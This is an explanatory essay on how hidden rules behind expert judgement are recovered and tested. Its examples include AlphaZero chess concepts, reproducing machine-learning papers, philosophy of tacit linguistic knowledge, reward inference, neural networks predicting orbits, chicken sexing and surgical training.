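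AlphaZero has a neural network that evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure that tries out sequences of moves. The search selects one line of play and also produces lines that it rates lower. For each position in these lines, the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues looked for a weighted sum of these numbers that was higher along the selected line than along the lower-rated ones.

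They did this as follows:

1. Take a position in which AlphaZero clearly prefers one line to another, and ignore cases where it rates the two almost equally.
2. Record the activations at each step of the preferred line, z⁺, and of the inferior line, z⁻.
3. Find weights v such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, where v·z is the weighted sum of the activations.
4. Among the weights that satisfy this, choose those with the smallest total size, ignoring signs. This tends to set most of them to zero.

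Suppose the network represented each position with only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) for one in the good line and (2, 1, 1) for one in the bad line. Only the middle number differs, so the procedure would put its weight on that number. In a real network many numbers differ at once, so Schut and colleagues added comparisons with inferior lines that branch off later from the preferred one. Each extra comparison rules out more possible weights. They also ran a version with the inequality reversed, because a good plan sometimes works by preventing something.

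Schut and colleagues call the resulting set of weights a concept. The method can't analyse a person's moves, because it uses the network's internal activations as well as its choices. It also assumes that a concept corresponds to a weighted sum, so it could miss concepts that the network represents in a more complicated way.

Fewer than 2% of the concepts passed tests for being teachable and novel. To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers gave examples of it to another AI program that had not already learned it, and checked whether the program got better at similar positions. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because they were not novel enough, meaning that positions from human games could account for them about as well as positions from AlphaZero's games.

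The 2025 version of *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* gives the example of a chess position in which White's queen and rook are well placed to attack the black king. Most players would capture a pawn with the rook. AlphaZero, playing White, instead moves the queen back to the first row to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the black king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept behind the move roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but say that such labels oversimplify. They had found weights that distinguished the good lines of play, but could not fully put the idea into words.

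*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to look for concepts without starting from human vocabulary. The study examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect familiar concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts that people have no names for, or they may represent the familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

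### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues couldn't fully state the concepts, so they taught them to four top grandmasters by example. Each grandmaster first looked for the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. The table shows how often their moves matched AlphaZero's.

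| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, and their average rose from 24% to about 47%. If they had learned nothing and the later positions were equally hard, all four scores would rise by chance about one time in sixteen. Each grandmaster also seems to have been tested on few positions, since scores such as 42% and 58% match five and seven correct answers out of twelve. The fourth grandmaster's gain could be a single extra correct answer.

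The trial had no control group of grandmasters who tried the same positions without studying AlphaZero's solutions, so the improvement might come from practice or from the later positions being easier. The grandmasters may also have learned something more general than the concepts, such as to distrust the obvious attacking move and look for a quiet one. A better trial would show a comparison group AlphaZero's solutions to positions that illustrate other concepts. If that group improved as much on the final test, the particular concepts would not explain the gain.

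The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero in selected positions, not whether the grandmasters won more games. AlphaZero is much stronger than they are, so copying it would usually help, but someone can learn to predict its moves without understanding how to follow them up. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans, although people often give convincing explanations for choices they never made.

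### Recovering steps that a research paper leaves out

Comparison can also reveal information that experts left out of a written account. Machine learning papers describe a method and its results but often omit details needed to write working code. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PaperRepro, a system that tries to recover these details. It uses a language model to write code for a paper and gets clues from related papers whose code is public.

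PaperRepro compares a paper with works it cites and decides, for each part of the method, whether to reuse existing code, adapt it or write something new. For example, one paper's method for recommending products needed a network linking similar items. Code from one related paper built the network once and kept it fixed, while code from another kept updating it. PaperRepro chose the fixed version, which matched the original paper's own code.

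The system then runs its code, compares the results with those in the paper, and revises the code. It also looks for practices that recur across similar papers, such as standard ways of preparing data. Li and colleagues associate these three stages with Collins's relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge.

They tested PaperRepro on 40 recent papers about recommendation systems, time series and networks of linked data. They mainly measured the gap in performance between the generated code and the official code, as a percentage of whichever performed better. Code that did not run counted as a gap of 100%. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%, compared with 34.72% for the best earlier system, AutoReproduce. It did best on long-term forecasting (3.27%) and worst on detecting anomalies in time series (25.44%). Both systems used the same language model, and AutoReproduce also takes code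 from cited papers, so access to such code does not by itself explain the improvement.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of PaperRepro to see how much each one contributed. On recommendation tasks, the full system had a gap of 10.77%. The gap rose to 21.77% without detailed comparison with individual related papers, 36.88% without the practices shared by groups of papers, and 49.55% without feedback from running the code. Comparison with other papers therefore helped a good deal, but feedback from running the code helped more.

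This feedback makes the main score harder to interpret. PaperRepro keeps revising its code to bring the results closer to those in the original paper, and the score then measures how close they are. It might match the reported number with a different method and never recover the step missing from the paper. Better evidence comes from human experts who read the code and judged its fidelity to the method, its experimental settings and its completeness. They gave PaperRepro an average of 8.49 out of 10 and AutoReproduce 6.23. All these figures come from PaperRepro's developers, who had not released their code when they wrote their own paper.

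The researchers who wrote the paper could probably have stated most of the missing details, since they had already written them into their own code. Li and colleagues also define tacit knowledge as decisions that an AI system can't determine from the paper alone but can determine with the help of other papers, their code and test runs. This definition excludes any detail that none of these would reveal, so the scores don't measure how much of experts' knowledge can't be recovered by comparison.

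## When different hidden rules produce the same outputs

Linguists have two rules that can explain why people reject "Who do you wanna win?", one about silent gaps and one about the subject of "wanna". Once a defender of the gap rule adds a condition to it, both rules fit all the judgements described above. This is underdetermination, in which different hidden structures would produce the same observed outputs. Hoffman raised the same worry about regression models of clinicians.

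Suppose a nurse judges infants by five signs, each present or absent, and decides whether to raise the alarm. There are 2⁵, or 32, possible combinations of signs, and so 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways of assigning an alarm or no alarm to each combination. After an observer has seen her judge 20 of the combinations, 12 remain, so 2¹², or 4,096, assignments still fit her judgments. If she is consistent, each new combination she judges halves that number, and after all 32 only one assignment is left.

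That last assignment specifies her answer in every case, but not how she reaches it. Perhaps she raises the alarm only when an infant has both poor colour and laboured breathing. She might check the colour first and look at the breathing only if the colour is poor, or do it the other way round, or remember all 32 combinations. These procedures give the same answer for every infant, so an observer cannot tell which one she uses by watching her judge more infants, and needs some other kind of evidence.

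### Behaviour that fits a rule and behaviour that a rule guides

In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished between fitting a rule and being guided by one. Behaviour fits a rule if it conforms to it. A rule guides behaviour, in Quine's sense, only if the person knows the rule and can state it. A cyclist's steering fits Polanyi's formula about speed and angle, but the formula doesn't guide her. A student of Latin who recites a rule about word endings before writing each sentence is guided by that rule.

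Noam Chomsky held that rules of grammar guide native speakers who cannot state them. This falls between merely behaving in a way that fits a rule and following a rule one can state. Quine objected that linguists can write two different grammars that allow exactly the same sentences. English speakers' behaviour would fit both, and the speakers could state neither. Quine asked what would make it true that one grammar guides them and the other merely fits their behaviour, and he thought that anyone who claimed this should explain what evidence supports it.

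Chomsky replied that this is ordinary scientific uncertainty. Astronomers have to infer what happens inside the sun from the light that leaves its surface. More than one theory will always fit the light, but astronomers still take their best theory to describe something real. Linguists also have evidence beyond which English sentences people accept. If all children are born with the same capacity for language, then facts about Japanese can be evidence for or against a theory of English.

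Chomsky seems right that Quine's two grammars look impossible to separate only if we ignore all evidence other than their outputs. But he assumes that the two grammars describe different states of the speaker. If they were just two notations for the same state, no evidence could favour either, and it wouldn't matter which a linguist used. So we need to know what it would take for a speaker to have one grammar in her head rather than the other.

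### Evans's language of a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans proposed an answer in 1981, using an imaginary language small enough to describe completely. Wright's *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986) sets out the example and criticises it. The language has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). A sentence is a predicate followed by a name, so there are 100 sentences. If "a" stands for John and "F" means "is bald", then "Fa" means that John is bald.

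One theory of this language is a list of 100 statements, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. Another theory has 21 statements: ten say whom the names stand for, ten say what the predicates mean, and one says how to combine them. It gives the meaning of "Fa" in steps:

1. "a" stands for John.
2. "F" is true of a thing if and only if that thing is bald.
3. A sentence made of a predicate and a name is true if and only if the predicate is true of whatever the name stands for.
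4. So "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.

The list and the word-by-word theory give the same 100 results, so a speaker's interpretations of the sentences can't show which one describes her. Evans answered that the two imply different causes for those interpretations. If the list describes her, she has 100 separate states, one for each sentence. If the word-by-word theory describes her, she has 20, one for each word. Two of these states explain how she understands any given sentence, and each state helps explain how she understands ten.

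We could then tell the theories apart by looking at how people learn and lose the language. Suppose we teach someone "Fa", "Ga" and "Fb", and she understands "Gb" without further help. We would expect this if she had learned the words, but not if she had learned three separate sentences. Or suppose a speaker has a stroke and stops understanding exactly ten sentences, all containing "a". One damaged state would explain this. If she had 100 independent states and ten failed at random, the chance that all ten lost sentences would share a word is about 1 in 870 billion.

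Neither kind of evidence is conclusive by itself. A learner might work out the sentences word by word, store the results, and then look them up. The way she learned would fit the word-by-word theory, but the theory that she uses a stored list would now describe her better. And a brain that stored 100 sentences separately might keep all those about John close together, so that one injury destroyed them all. Finding both patterns would make a much stronger case for the word-by-word theory, since each of these alternatives explains only one of them.

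Evans did not think that the 20 states were beliefs. A rat that has been sick after eating some food will avoid it, and we might say that it believes the food is poisonous. But the rat only avoids the food, while a person with that belief could use it in many other ways, such as warning her family, poisoning an enemy, or taking small doses to build up resistance. A speaker's grasp of what "a" stands for looks more like the rat's state, because it only helps her interpret sentences containing "a". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, everyone in this debate agrees that if speakers know a theory of their language, that knowledge differs in important ways from ordinary knowledge.

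#### Davies's refinement and Wright's objections

Wright noticed that Evans gave the speaker 20 states although the theory has 21 statements. The statement without a matching state is the rule for combining names with predicates, which the theory needs to derive the meaning of any sentence. Evans had defined knowing a name as being disposed to understand it when combined with any predicate the speaker knows, so the 20 states already included the rule, and a separate state for it would have added nothing.

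Martin Davies published a more exact version in 1987. He required the causes of the speaker's judgements to have the same structure as the derivations in the theory. Wherever the theory uses one statement to derive the meanings of several sentences, the speaker must have one state that helps to cause her judgements about all of them. The theory uses the rule of combination for all 100 sentences, so a speaker who tacitly knows that theory must have one state that helps to cause all 100 judgements.

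Evidence of this extra state would be hard to find in Evans's language, because a speaker who lost it would stop understanding everything, just as one who went deaf would. The evidence would be easier to find in a slightly richer language, where the same words could also form 100 questions by a different rule. A speaker who lost all the statements but kept all the questions would still know the words, so she must have lost something specific to making statements.

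Wright's main objection is harder to answer. He asks why we shouldn't keep the list of 100 sentence meanings and add a note about causes, such as "one state of the brain is involved in understanding every sentence that contains 'a'". This would explain the patterns of learning and loss without crediting the speaker with knowing what "a" stands for. One reply is that the list and the note don't predict anything about new words. If the language gains an eleventh predicate, the word-by-word theory gives the meanings of ten new sentences once we know what the predicate means, while someone using the list must write ten new entries. That seems a good reason to prefer the word-by-word theory, though perhaps only because it is more convenient to use.

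Wright also objects that Evans's definitions are circular, because they define knowing a name in terms of knowing predicates and knowing a predicate in terms of knowing names. He grants that understanding a word partly consists in understanding sentences made with other words. But he thinks that a description of a disposition should make clear what it is a disposition to do and when it will show itself, and that Evans's definition of knowing a name makes this clear only to someone who already understands what it is to know a predicate.

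He himself suggests that we could explain how a homing pigeon navigates by first writing a program that would get it home using only what it can sense, and then finding out how its brain carries out something like that program. The brain need not have a separate state for each line of the program. If the same is true of speakers and experts, a recovered rule could be correct even if no injury ever removes exactly one part of it. Evidence from loss would then be more useful for supporting a rule than for refuting one.

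### What someone wants and how they go wrong

An observer may want to know what someone is trying to achieve as well as how she reaches her answers. In computer science, inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Researchers represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and look for one that would explain what the agent does.

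Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that behaviour alone cannot determine which reward function an agent is following. A reward function that gives every action zero fits any behaviour, because every action is then optimal. Ng and Russell avoided this solution by preferring reward functions under which the observed behaviour does much better than the alternatives.

That approach assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants, and people often aren't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if we don't know how rational the agent is. They divide the explanation of behaviour into two parts:

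- The reward function, R, is what the person wants.
- The planner, p, turns what she wants into actions. It includes all her skill, biases and mistakes.

Her policy, π, is what she does in every situation. A planner p and a reward function R explain her behaviour if p(R) = π, meaning the planner produces her policy when given that reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching her for longer would not help. Their first theorem is that every reward function can explain every policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

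Suppose a chess player usually wins but blunders when short of time. The ordinary explanation is that she wants to win and time pressure makes her play badly. Armstrong and Mindermann's results imply that at least four other explanations fit all her moves equally well.

| Planner and reward | What she wants | How she chooses moves |
|---|---|---|
| p, R (the ordinary explanation) | To win | Well, except when short of time |
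| p<sub>π</sub>, 0 | Nothing | She would play these moves whatever she wanted |
| p<sub>g</sub>, R<sub>π</sub> | To play exactly the moves she plays, including the blunders | Perfectly |
| −p<sub>g</sub>, −R<sub>π</sub> | To avoid exactly the moves she plays | As badly as possible |
| −p, −R | To lose | So badly that she usually wins, except when short of time |

Here p<sub>g</sub> is a "greedy" planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. R<sub>π</sub> gives 1 to whatever the player does and 0 to everything else. A minus sign in front of a planner means it treats each reward function as its negative. The two minus signs in the last two rows therefore cancel, and she makes the same moves.

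Most people would dismiss the alternatives as absurd and might hope to exclude them by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this doesn't work. They measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The argument goes as follows:

1. Any planner and reward function that explain her behaviour also give us a description of that behaviour, because we only have to apply the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of what she does.
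2. Given a description of what she does, a few short instructions are enough to construct any of the explanations in the middle three rows.
3. If those instructions have length *c*, then K(p<sub>π</sub>, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + *c* for every p and R that explain her behaviour, and the same holds for the other two.
4. These three explanations are therefore within *c* of the simplest one possible.
5. Turning the ordinary explanation into the last row requires only two minus signs, so those two explanations are about equally complex.

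The result depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the ordinary explanation, which would make that explanation the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that in any reasonable language the instructions in the second step are short, though they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

Armstrong and Mindermann also think the ordinary explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, but they argue for this rather than prove it. A full account of someone's mistakes needs a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, an observer who prefers simple explanations would choose an absurd one. Even if they are wrong, preferring simplicity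 wouldn't tell him whether the player wants to win or to lose.

People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. For example, the player's groan after a blunder is itself more behaviour, and it counts as evidence that she didn't mean to make the move only if we already assume that people groan at what they didn't want.

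The difficulty is less serious for most expert knowledge. When a nurse raises the alarm over an infant who seems well, a blood test can help show whether she has noticed something or made a mistake, but there is no similar test of whether the chess player wanted to win.

### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a law of gravitation, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², in which the force between two bodies grows with their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. Someone who saw only accurate predictions of an orbit couldn't tell which method had produced them.

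In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) created this situation by training a neural network to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect.

To find out what lay behind the network's predictions, Vafa and colleagues gave it small amounts of data about a new task and looked at how it generalised. Many rules fit a small dataset, so the rule a learner picks indicates what it already assumed. A physicist who saw a few examples of forces on planets, for instance, would guess that the forces depended on mass and distance.

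The researchers first trained the network further on the forces acting on planets in our own solar system, giving it 1% of the true values, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three did not include distance, and one was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. As a check, they gave a very simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

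Vafa and colleagues say that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but it probably didn't contain five laws. The search program has to return some formula, however messy the predictions are, so the odd formulas may only show that the network's predictions were poor. The simple predictor also had the advantage of receiving the masses directly. In the main simulation, a planet's mass hardly affects its path, so the network could not have learned the mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the network still did not recover the law.

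Vafa and colleagues' experiments with the board game Othello suggest that a network may instead learn only enough about the board to work out which moves are legal. Networks trained on records of games nearly always made legal moves. But when the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces on the wrong squares, though the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. Someone who tested it only on legal moves could easily have concluded that it tracked the position correctly.

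*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why the orbit network had failed. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. It learned only a rough map of space, so it could not have calculated distances accurately.

Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary numerical coordinates and varied how many past positions each network could use. They checked how well a weighted sum of the numbers inside each network could reproduce the force on the planet or the shape of its ellipse.

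| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse to the path and continue it. Networks with more past positions predicted orbits more accurately, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. So picking the network with the best predictions would have taken us further from Newton's law.

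It is less certain that the network with two positions had learned Newton's law itself. Liu and colleagues gave the sun the same mass in every simulation, so the network could not have learned how force depends on mass. Vafa and colleagues also point out that a network may not use a quantity just because it can be calculated from the network's internal numbers. The values of about 0.9 in the table show that each network also contained a good deal of information about the quantity it supposedly did not rely on.

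### Evidence that can separate the rules

Mistakes are often the easiest evidence to get. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column will get 35 for 58 − 23, and so will a child who understands subtraction. But the first child will get 25 for 52 − 37 instead of 15, and a merely careless child would not keep making that particular mistake. If an expert's errors follow a pattern, a proposed rule should reproduce the errors as well as the right answers.

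Reaction times can help distinguish two procedures even when they agree on every case. If the nurse checks colour first, she should quickly dismiss any infant with good colour, whatever his breathing. If she checks breathing first, she should be quick whenever the breathing is normal. The difference would be small, and she might respond faster to colour only because it is easier to see, so an observer would also want to watch where she looks.

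Interfering with the process is usually more informative, as when Pfungst put blinders on Hans. With a neural network, a researcher can go further and change the internal numbers. If a network uses force to predict an orbit, increasing the number that represents force should make the predicted path curve more sharply. If the path stays the same, the network was not relying on that number. Experimenters can rarely do anything so precise to a human expert, so they have to rely on injuries, or on hiding and altering the cues she sees.

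Unusual cases can also help distinguish procedures that give the same results under ordinary conditions. For example, a heavy object passing through a solar system would pull a planet off its ellipse. Someone who predicted the orbit by continuing the ellipse would then be wrong, while someone who calculated forces could include the new object. Similarly, a minimal pair can distinguish two rules of grammar that differ on at least one sentence. But a person who fails in an unusual case may still know the right rule and be unable to apply it under strange conditions.

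Sometimes it isn't worth the effort to work out which rule an expert uses. A hospital that wants to know which infants need a blood test can use any rule that matches the nurse's judgements, whether she looks at colour or breathing first. The order would matter if the hospital moved her to a ward where the lighting made colour hard to judge, because a nurse who started with breathing might dismiss an infant without ever noticing its colour.

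Ambiguity about goals can matter even when two explanations predict all the same behavior. Someone who thinks the chess player wants to win and someone who thinks she wants to lose will predict the same moves. But if they try to help her, the first will teach her to manage her time better and the second will advise her to resign.

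## Testing a recovered rule on new cases and new learners

A recovered rule may fit every judgement an observer has seen an expert make and still get the next one wrong. There are four ways to test it, and each generally demands more of the rule than the one before:

1. See whether the rule predicts the expert's judgements on held-out cases, which are cases that nobody used in building it.
2. See whether it gets the truth right in the cases where the expert does.
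3. Alter the cue that the rule names and see whether the expert's judgement changes.
4. Give a novice the rule and no other help, and see whether she performs like the expert.

### What each test can show

Testing on held-out cases can reveal that a rule fits only the cases it was built from. If a nurse has judged 20 different combinations of signs, a long enough list of exceptions will fit all 20 judgements but be useless for a twenty-first combination. Held-out cases are much worse at separating two rules that rarely disagree. If two rules give different answers for 5% of infants, only about five in a random hundred will help distinguish the rules, so it is better to pick infants on whom they disagree. The test also doesn't show that the nurse is right, since a rule can predict her mistakes too.

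Checking a rule against the truth requires comparing its results with the expert's case by case, as well as overall. Suppose a nurse and a rule are each right about 90% of infants. They may be right about the same infants, or the rule may be wrong about a tenth of the infants, all of whom she gets right, in which case it has missed something she knows. Even a rule that is right whenever she is may have nothing to do with her method, since a good blood test would also agree with her about most infants.

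Altering a cue shows whether the expert depends on it. *A perceptual field test in object experts using gaze-contingent eye tracking* describes a face-recognition experiment by Van Belle and colleagues in which a mask followed people's eyes as they looked at a picture. The mask hid either the feature they were looking at, such as the mouth, or everything except that feature. People recognised upright faces about as well when the mask hid only that feature as when they could see the whole face, but did poorly when they could see only one feature at a time. So a rule that names a single feature, such as a long nose, cannot describe how they recognise a face. With upside-down faces, they did worst when the mask hid the feature they were looking at.

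If altering a cue makes no difference, the result is harder to interpret, because the expert may normally rely on that cue and switch to another when it is missing.

Teaching the rule to a novice tests whether it is complete. The documents describing the TEA laser failed a similar test, because competent readers could not build the laser from them. A computer that receives an infant's colour as a number can test how a rule combines the cues, but a novice has to see the colour herself, so teaching her also tests whether the rule explains what to look for. We learn less about how the expert works from her success than from altering a cue, because she may reach the same answers in another way.

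### A one-minute lesson in sexing chicks

Epistemologists imagine a chicken-sexer who has no idea how she tells male chicks from female. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that real experts say they don't know how they make many of their decisions. But Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, found a rule for the task that novices could read in about a minute.

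Egg producers want to remove male chicks before spending money on feeding them, but a rooster's comb appears only after about a month. A professional sexer therefore opens the chick's vent with her thumbs and, under a bright lamp, spends about half a second looking at the bead, a bump about the size of a pinhead. Professionals can sort 1,000 chicks an hour and get more than 98% right.

Irving Biederman, a psychologist who studied how people recognise objects, had tried on and off for almost twenty years to see the difference between male and female chicks in 18 photographs that T. H. Canfield published in 1941. Then a newspaper ran an article about Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. Biederman and Shiffrar watched Carlson work, interviewed him and asked him to circle the critical area in each photograph. Once they knew where to look, they saw for themselves that the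 bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They drew the shapes for Carlson, who agreed that these distinguished the sexes. Some sexers had already put part of the rule into words, calling males "round" and females "pointy".

To test the rule, Biederman and Shiffrar asked 36 students and faculty members to sort the photographs, telling them that half showed males. Half the participants then read a sheet of instructions for finding the two large side lobes near the bottom of the picture and looking between the ends of the lobes or slightly above. A male's bead would look round and full, like a ball or a watermelon. A female's would look flat, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. Everyone then sorted the photographs again in a different order.

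The novices averaged 60.5% correct before the instructions and 84% after them. Novices who repeated the test without instructions fell from 59.0% to 54.1%, so repeating the test did not help by itself. Five professionals averaged 72% on the same photographs.

Biederman and Shiffrar also counted how many people in each group got each of the 18 photographs right. The correlation between the novices' and the professionals' counts was 0.21 before the instructions and 0.82 afterwards, so the novices now tended to miss the same photographs as the professionals. This is better evidence that the rule captures the professionals' skill than the rise in accuracy is, because a rule unrelated to that skill could also have raised accuracy.

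Five people give only a rough idea of which photographs professionals find hard. When Biederman and Shiffrar split the five at random into two groups, the groups' scores correlated only 0.57. With a standard correction for this noise, even novices whose pattern of difficulty matched that of professionals in general would be expected to correlate only about 0.85 with these five. The observed 0.82 is therefore close to the highest correlation that could be expected.

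In one photograph, the angle made a female's concave bead look convex, and all five professionals called her male. This was an accidental test of what happens when the cue changes. A proper test would be to retouch several photographs so that only the shape of the bead changed, and see whether the professionals changed their answers.

### From photographs to live birds

Biederman and Shiffrar tested the rule on the same 18 photographs they had studied to find it. They knew the sex of each chick, so in effect they fitted the rule to the correct answers, with Carlson showing them where to look. A feature that separates nine males from nine females might do so partly by chance. Carlson's agreement and the other sexers' descriptions make this unlikely, but new photographs would have given a better estimate of the rule's accuracy.

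The instructed novices also came from one university and the uninstructed ones from another. That probably matters little, because the two groups began with similar scores and only one improved.

Canfield had chosen photographs to illustrate rare and difficult types, so the results don't show that a minute's reading made novices better than professionals. Biederman and Shiffrar therefore also calculated how well each group would have done if each type had appeared as often as it does among real chicks.

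| Group | All photographs counted equally | Weighted by how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

The weighting closes about half the gap between the professionals' score and their usual accuracy. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect the rest comes from testing them on photographs. Professionals learn on live birds, and when a chick is ambiguous they can press and release the bead to see its shape more clearly. None of those interviewed had seen photographs of chicks' genitals before, and most had reservations about judging from them.

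The novices did not have to hold a chick, expose the bead without injuring the bird, or decide in half a second. Biederman and Shiffrar think it highly unlikely that the novices could have matched professionals on the job.

They would also have made too many mistakes. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers one cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each error, so sexers had to be right about 97.2% of the time to break even. Someone right 89.8% of the time would have owed the hatchery about $2.67 for every hundred chicks. The professionals said they had needed about two and a half months to reach 95%, and another two to six years to reach their best. They spent much of that time learning rare types, for which the simple rule is least useful.

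### Training built on what experts do

A trial with soldiers came much closer to working conditions. The US Army's hand-held metal detector was good at finding mines with plenty of metal, but in tests in 1991 soldiers found only 3% of replicas of the M14, a small plastic mine. A few very experienced operators did far better with the same equipment, including Floyd Rockwell, a Vietnam veteran who cleared mines for a humanitarian group. According to Scientific American, the psychologist James Staszewski filmed Rockwell and a protégé sweeping for dud mines. Their technique differed from the one the Army taught.

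Staszewski (2002), in *Mine detection expertise and training based on expert skill*, describes teaching soldiers the experts' technique. Twenty combat engineers who had just finished standard training found 57% of simulated mines and only 16% of the M14 replicas. Some of them then had 12 to 15 hours of instruction and practice in the technique, and then found 94% of the simulated mines. On a gravel road with real mines that could not explode, they found 97%, including every M14. All eight soldiers available for that test found at least 90%, which is strong evidence that the experts' success did not depend on a rare talent. The Army later adopted the training.

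Besides being taught the rule, these soldiers practised for hours and learned immediately whether they had found each mine, which might have improved their results even with the Army's old method. A stricter trial would give the control group the same amount of practice in that method.

In surgery, instructors have built similar training from cognitive task analysis, which involves watching several experts and interviewing them about the steps of an operation, the decisions at each step and the reasons for those decisions, and what can go wrong. Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, found 12 studies of such training with 327 participants, and pooled the randomised trials that had comparable results. They report standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of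 the scores.

| Outcome | Trials pooled | Standardised mean difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the procedure | 4 | 1.36 | 0.67 to 2.05 |
| Technical performance, surgical trainees | 4 | 2.06 | 1.17 to 2.96 |
| Technical performance, with a trial of medical students added | 5 | 1.58 | 0.31 to 2.85 |

These are very large effects. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 1.36 puts the average trainee in the new training above about 91% of those taught conventionally, and a difference of 2.06 puts them above about 98%. But the confidence intervals are wide because the trials were small. *The use of cognitive task analysis to improve the learning of percutaneous tracheostomy placement* (Sullivan, Brown and colleagues, 2007) randomly assigned 20 surgical residents to either the new or the conventional training in how to insert a breathing tube through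 the neck. A month later, the nine with the new training averaged 43.5 points and the other eleven 35.2. After six months the averages were 39.4 and 31.8, so both groups had lost some skill but the gap between them had hardly shrunk.

It is less clear how much of the benefit came from what the experts revealed. In one trial, the new training was an interactive website and the control group had a printed manual, so the format itself may have helped. Edwards and colleagues point to another trial in which a study day and a multimedia tool, both built from expert interviews, worked equally well, which suggests that the format may not matter much. Only seven of the 12 studies explained how the researchers had obtained the experts' knowledge, and the studies of Touch Surgery, a phone app for rehearsing operations, were not among them. *Cognitive Training in Orthopaedic Surgery* describes a trial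 in which 100 medical students learned a hand operation from either the app or a video lecture. App users scored 89.3% on a multiple-choice test, against 75.6% for the others, but we can't treat this as a test of a recovered rule without knowing where the app's content came from.

The surgical trials also compared trainees with other trainees, so they show that the interviews produced useful teaching material, but not that the trainees came to make the same decisions as the experts. To test that, researchers would need to give trainees and experts the same difficult cases and compare their answers case by case, as Biederman and Shiffrar did with photographs.

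Most of the trials measured performance on simulators or models. Only one, on inserting a catheter into a large vein, reported outcomes for patients. There were two complications in the conventionally trained group and none in the other, too few to show a difference. *Competency-based simulation training for procedural skills* (Vermylen, Cohen and Cook, 2025) reviewed another kind of surgical training, simulation courses in which trainees must reach a set standard. Compared with other simulation courses, these had a large effect on tests of skill but only small effects on what people did in practice and on patients. Training based on expert interviews might also lose much of its advantage outside the simulator.

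### Replacing an expert's method or describing it

Biederman and Shiffrar also give a rule for telling NATO tanks from Warsaw Pact tanks. In a set of seven drawings, a tank belongs to the Warsaw Pact if the back of its turret is completely curved, without notches. Anyone who has read this rule can sort all seven correctly. But an experienced observer might recognise a Leopard from a glimpse of the grill at its back, without looking at the turret, and remember that it is a NATO tank. The turret rule would then give the same answers as the observer without describing how she reaches them.

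The two methods would give different results for a new NATO tank with a smoothly curved turret. The novice would confidently call it an enemy, while the observer would notice that she did not recognise it.

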